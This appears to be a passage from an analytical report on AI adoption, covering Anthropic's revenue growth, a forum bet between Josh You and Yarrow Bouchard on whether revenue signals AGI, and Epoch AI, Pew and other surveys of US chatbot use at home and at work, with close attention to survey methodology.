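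A few business customers can also have a very large effect on revenue. Willison (2026) relayed an Axios report, based on a single unnamed source, that one company had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month after failing to limit its employees' use. It would take 25 million people paying $20 each to bring in as much. This is an extreme case: annualized, that spending comes to $6 billion, about 13% of Anthropic's $47 billion in annualized revenue at the time. You and Bye suggested that coding agents may have driven the acceleration in 2026, and most people who use chatbots don't use coding agents.

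### You's argument that revenue tracks usefulness

Josh You argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the discussion under *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, that revenue tracks how useful language models are, and that as they become more useful they come closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If the models earned $10 trillion or more a year while still improving quickly, he would take that as a strong sign that they were AGI or had many of its important elements.

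In his comments, he quoted an analysis by the technology research firm Exponential View, which found that fast-growing software companies' growth rates usually fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. He also quoted its statement that such fast growth at OpenAI's and Anthropic's size was "previously thought impossible".

Josh You applied this to 2026. Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter, a pace that would mean roughly 80-fold growth in a year. He called it "stupid" to project that rate over the rest of the year and expected a slowdown within months. But he thought Anthropic would probably still be more than doubling its revenue each year when it became as large as the biggest technology companies.

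Yarrow Bouchard objected in the thread that profitable but narrow AI, or an investment bubble, would fit the same revenue figures. Bouchard also objected to extending a trend without explaining what causes it. Bouchard's example was the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's, whose revenue grew by about 15% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, its revenue would pass the current size of the US economy in about 60 years, not the 30 that Bouchard gave. Josh You answered that growth as fast as Anthropic's would be remarkable even for a sandwich chain, but that only AI becomes more like AGI as it becomes more useful.

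That reply deals with the sandwich example better than with the objection behind it. Josh You also wrote that Anthropic's growth had ruled out the possibility that language models were just another advance like the internet or smartphones, whose leading companies came to earn about $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then approaching $45 billion, less than a twentieth of that amount, so his conclusion still depended on several more years of rapid growth.

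Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. It includes money that customers waste, as the company in the Axios story apparently did, and leaves out whatever free users gain. Another commenter put the value of AI at about six times its revenue, but the number came from an AI system's estimate.

Bouchard proposed a bet on Anthropic's revenue. Josh You would win if annualized revenue reached at least $200 billion by 1 June 2027, and Bouchard would win otherwise. The threshold extrapolated Anthropic's revenue of $30 billion for one more year at its average growth rate over the previous three years. Bouchard thought this unlikely, pointing out that Anthropic's own leaked projection was only about $150 billion in 2029.

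Josh You accepted the bet, with $20 going to a charity of the winner's choice, and gave himself a 60–70% chance of winning. He added the condition that $50 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2027 should also count, because Anthropic would probably be a public company by that year and report its revenue every quarter. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026).

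On 20 July 2026 Bouchard wrote that the bet with Josh You was not final and that they were still working out the details by email. By the end of that month Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion, after growing about sevenfold in seven months. For Josh You to win, it would have to roughly triple to $200 billion in the following ten months. He also benefits from Anthropic's accounting, which records the full price of cloud sales, because revenue would reach $200 billion later under OpenAI's method.

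## What Epoch's surveys show about use at home and at work

In early March 2026, half of American adults said they had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). Epoch AI commissioned that survey and has polled Americans since late 2025. Caroline Falkman Olsson, Yafah Edelman, Amreeta Das and Jaeho Lee wrote up the 2026 results.

### Two survey designs

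The poll with Blue Rose Research, which ran from 25 November to 3 December 2025, represents registered voters. Ipsos conducts the 2026 surveys on its KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel that it recruits by sampling home addresses. Epoch AI weights the answers to census benchmarks, so they represent all US adults. The first Ipsos wave, on 3–5 March, had 2,021 respondents.

In the late-2025 poll, 35% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. In March the shares were 31% and 21%. The drop is weak evidence that anyone stopped using chatbots, because one survey covered registered voters and the other covered all adults, and the two firms found their respondents in different ways.

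A question's wording can affect survey results more than the choice of pollster. In November 2025, Blue Rose asked people how often they used AI tools, and 38.9% said at least once or twice a week. In the poll that began late that month, it listed services and asked which ones people had used in the past seven days. Epoch AI found that 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women had used at least one. The list may have reminded people of tools they had forgotten, such as Microsoft's Copilot. The second question also counted people who don't usually use AI but happened to that week.

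Some people tick boxes on a list without reading, so Epoch's lists include an invented service, "Clarity AI". In the March wave, 25 people (1.2% of the sample) claimed to use it or subscribe to it, and Epoch's researchers removed them from their later analyses. That many careless answers would make little difference to ChatGPT's share but could make a large difference to Claude's, which was about 3%.

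Weighting also makes a survey less precise. For the Ipsos waves, Epoch AI calculates its intervals from an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is each respondent's weight. If 50 people have a weight of 1 and another 50 have a weight of 3, the sample of 100 is only as precise as one of 80 equally weighted people. The intervals for the late-2025 poll don't include this correction, so they are probably a little too narrow.

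### Weekly use of each chatbot

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults on 17–23 February 2026, about two weeks before Epoch's March wave. In *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, Pew reports higher shares than Epoch for every major chatbot. Pew asked which chatbots people "ever use", which includes anyone who opens one every few months. Epoch's weekly shares come from the full questionnaire that Ipsos (2026) published.

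| Service | Used in the past week (Ipsos, March) | Ever use (Pew Research Center, February) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini | 21% | 24% |
| Meta AI | 8% | 14% |
| Claude | 3% | 6% |

Gemini's two figures are oddly close, probably because Pew asked about "chatbots" and Epoch about "AI services", and many people encounter Gemini without opening a chatbot. If both surveys had measured the same thing, seven in eight of the people who ever use Gemini would have used it that week, compared with about seven in ten for ChatGPT.

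Epoch checked this by asking how people had reached the services that companies build into other products, and people could choose more than one answer. Of the Gemini users who answered, 47% had seen an AI summary at the top of Google's search results, 32% had used Gemini inside another Google product such as Gmail, and only 39% had typed a question into the Gemini app or website. Since 21% of adults had used Gemini, this means that about 8% of adults used it as a standalone chatbot. The estimate is rough because only 264 people answered the question, while 21% of the sample would be more than 400. Meta AI's users mostly reached it through WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, and 21% went to its own app or website.

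In March, 34% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it on one day, 49% on two to five days and 16% on six or seven. These near-daily users were about 8% of all adults. Das, Falkman Olsson and Edelman report in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (2026) that the near-daily share of adults had grown to 19% by August. Some people must have started using AI more often, because new users alone can't explain that increase. If the near-daily share of weekly users had stayed at 16%, near-daily users could not have exceeded 16% of adults, even if every adult used AI each week.

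The March answers imply that between 16% and 28% of adults were daily active users, meaning they used AI on an average day, depending on where people fell within the range of two to five days. That is at least twice the share of near-daily users.

The latest wave, on 9–11 October 2026, had 2,015 respondents and began a monthly series. Its results can't extend the earlier near-daily figures, because Epoch AI changed the top answer from "6–7 days" to "5 or more days". The question now covers the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", which some people may have taken to mean the last calendar week. Respondents are also now told at the start that "AI service" means consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude. This may lead fewer people to count a search summary as using Gemini, which could explain part of any change in Gemini's share between the March and October waves.

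### Claude's growth in spring 2026

In April, Edelman, Falkman Olsson and Lee reported in a data insight for Epoch AI that use of Claude had risen by more than 40% in a month. They compared three survey waves, each with a new sample.

| Dates (2026) | Respondents | Used Claude in the past week | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 March | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4–3.6% |
| 13–15 March | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7–5.2% |
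| 3–5 April | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4–5.4% |

All of the increase came in the ten days between the first two waves. Only about 50 to 90 people in each wave had used Claude, so a few dozen answers account for the difference.

To test for a trend, they converted Claude's share p in each of the three waves into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitted a straight line through the points, giving more weight to the more precise waves. They used a one-sided test, which checks only for growth, and got a p-value of 0.0448. If Claude's share had been flat, chance alone would produce a rise at least this steep about 4.5% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. A two-sided test, which also allows for a decline, would roughly double the p-value to 0.09 and miss the threshold.

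Claude was the only service in the survey with a significant increase. With ten services and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the results are independent. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. Claude's p-value is about nine times that. Edelman, Falkman Olsson and Lee acknowledge that Claude's trend would not remain significant after such a correction, but they treat it as a single test that they had specified in advance. That is a fair defense of the claim that Claude grew, but a weaker defense of the claim that *only* Claude grew, which depends on having tested the others.

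A separate survey by Edison Research provides better support. It put Claude's weekly use at 4% of adults in February and 9% in May, according to PPC Land. The February figure is close to Epoch's, and the May figure suggests that the March increase lasted.

Edison Research (2026) equates 65% of adults with 175.5 million people, which implies about 270 million US adults. On that base, 4.3% is 11.6 million weekly Claude users, with an interval of 9.2 to 14.6 million that reflects only sampling error.

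### Household income

Falkman Olsson and Lee pooled the same three waves to compare the household incomes of each service's users. They found that 79.8% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, compared with 60.3% of ChatGPT's, 55.9% of Gemini's and 36.5% of Meta AI's. About 50% of all US adults live in such households, according to the census figures Epoch AI used as a baseline.

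The Claude result is based on 201 people, compared with 1,611 for ChatGPT. Roughly 40 of the Claude users lived in households with incomes below $100,000, and the 2.5% below $25,000 would be about five people. The sample is too small to describe Claude's poorer users, but large enough to show that its users are unusually well off. The 90% interval for the share of Claude users with household incomes of $100,000 or more is 75.2–84.4%, and its lower end is far above ChatGPT's upper end of 62.3%.

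The Decoder reports that, in the same data, 6% of people in richer households had used Claude in the past week, 37% had used ChatGPT and 44% had used no AI at all. The pooled figures imply that about 1.5% of adults in households below $100,000 had used Claude. The data cover household income, not personal income, so a student living with well-paid parents counts as a high earner.

### AI at work

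Epoch's three main findings on work, in order of publication, are 36%, half and one in five. Epoch asked a different question of a different group each time, so the figures don't show that use rose and then fell sharply.

| Fieldwork | What respondents reported | Base | Result | Approximate share of all adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Using AI to help with work in the past week | Weekly AI users, with or without a job | 36% | 21% |
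| March 2026 | Using AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks | Employed weekly AI users | 51% | 18% |
| July 2026 | AI now doing work they used to hand to another person | All employed adults | 20% | 13% |

The last column puts the results on a roughly common base. It uses the 719 employed AI users in the March sample and, for July, the 1,747 adults whom Ipsos (2026) interviewed, 1,106 of them employed. The shares still don't form a trend, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who uses AI for work every day, but even more at home, counts in the 2025 result but not in the March one. The July question was stricter than either.

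The same survey question can give different results depending on who is counted. In March, Epoch asked employed AI users whether AI now did parts of their job that they used to do themselves. Of all employed AI users, 20% said yes. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), by Falkman Olsson and Edelman, gives 27% because it counts only those who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Similarly, 15% of all employed AI users had started doing new tasks because of AI, compared with 21% of the narrower group.

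In July, Falkman Olsson, Edelman and Das asked about ten common office tasks, such as analyzing data and keeping records. Respondents counted toward the 20% if AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously passed to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that the highest figure for a single task was 7.1%, for analyzing data. The 20% combines all ten tasks, so a longer list would probably have produced a higher number. It also doesn't count lost jobs, since the coworker may have moved on to other work.

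AI more often helped with part of a task than took it over. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that work, but only 10% said AI did all or nearly all of it. Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all. Falkman Olsson, Edelman and Das point out that this could be because people give AI a larger share of the work on tasks it does well.

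### Who provides the AI that people use at work

In the late-2025 poll, about 18% of weekly AI users said their job provided a chatbot, and another 18% didn't know. Since 36% had used AI for work, Epoch AI concluded that many people were using free or personal accounts. These percentages include retired people and others without jobs, so the share of workers whose job provided a chatbot is higher than 18%.

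In the March survey, a third of people who used AI for work had used a service that their employer paid for or provided, 11% had used both an employer's service and a personal one, and 50% had used only a personal subscription or none. Employed AI users with paid access were more likely to use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Of those on free plans, 38% did so, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those whose employer provided it. Employers may encourage use by buying subscriptions, or heavy users may ask for them.

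Free plans are common at work, but less so in technical jobs. According to Epoch AI, Das and Falkman Olsson found that 67% of AI users in computer, engineering and science jobs used AI that their employer provided.

The Ramp AI Index measures the share of US businesses that pay for AI, using corporate card spending by customers of the finance company Ramp. In July 2025 Arden Berg and Anson Ho put this share at nearly 40%, after weighting it by industry because Ramp has many customers in technology and finance. They were still wary of the number because Ramp's customers may adopt new products early. The index also counts a company with one subscription and a thousand employees the same as a company where everyone uses AI, and it misses employees who use free plans.

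Surveys of workers differ nearly as much from one another. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives 55%, based on questions about 11 specific tasks. Results also depend heavily on how often workers must use AI to be counted. In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 workers in the fall of 2025, 12% used AI at work daily, about a quarter at least a few times a week and nearly half at least a few times a year, The Independent reports.

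### Checking answers against recorded histories

All of these surveys depend on memory, and the ChatGPT usage explorer by Das, Edelman and Falkman Olsson offers a partial check. In its 8.3 million recorded messages, the median active user sent 36 a month in 2025, or about eight a week. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* asked people how many messages they had sent in the past seven days, with answer ranges such as 3–10 and 11–50. If people remember accurately, a typical user should choose 3–10, though the match would not be exact because the question covered every chatbot and people skip some weeks.

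A stricter test would be to ask people who have shared their histories the survey questions, then compare each person's answers with the record. This could reveal people who forget using ChatGPT or misjudge how often they use it. But everyone in Epoch's panel used ChatGPT in 2026, so the test couldn't show how many non-users wrongly claim to have used it. The histories therefore can't confirm that 31% of adults use ChatGPT each week.

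Volunteered chatbot conversations are a limited check on how much people use AI for work. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 Americans who volunteered them between July 2025 and June 2026. Health is the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten, and work ranks lower. This does not necessarily contradict Epoch's finding that half of employed AI users use it at least as much for work as outside it. A nurse's question about a drug could be about health and still be part of her job, and people may be unable or unwilling to share chats from an employer's account.

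### Comparison with earlier technologies

In "After the ChatGPT Moment", Berg and Ho compared ChatGPT with technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens, using a chart of the share of US households that had each one over time. They measured how long each took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households and fitted a trend line for each level. The time to reach 70% fell from about 40 years for technologies introduced around 1900 to 17 years for those introduced around 2000. Extending the lines to 2022, when ChatGPT was released, gives 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Berg and Ho estimated that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of the population, and about six months more to reach 30%.

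They included only technologies that had reached 70% by 2005, when the data ended, which excluded the internet. They acknowledged that this selection introduces a bias but found that it didn't change their conclusions much. Comparing people with households probably works against ChatGPT, because a household counts if just one member uses a technology. But opening a free website takes far less commitment than wiring a house.

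The ChatGPT shares are also less certain than survey results, because Berg and Ho derived them from website visits, as they did the daily figure. The estimates are sensitive to the American share of those visits, which Berg and Ho put at 15.7% for their daily estimate. Applying that share to the 500 million weekly users reported for the end of March 2025 would mean that about 23% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly. An estimate of 30% would require an American share of about 20%, or a later and larger worldwide count.

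Epoch's survey suggests that the 30% estimate was too high. It would have meant about 102 million people in spring 2025, while 31% of adults in March 2026 is only about 84 million, even though ChatGPT had grown much larger worldwide in between. The survey leaves out children, but a quarter of all Americans under 18 would have to be users to account for the difference. Americans may visit the site more often than other users do, or survey respondents may forget some of their use. The comparison with older technologies holds even with an error of this size. Even if only 20% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025, it had passed 10% in less than three years, while the trend predicted eight.
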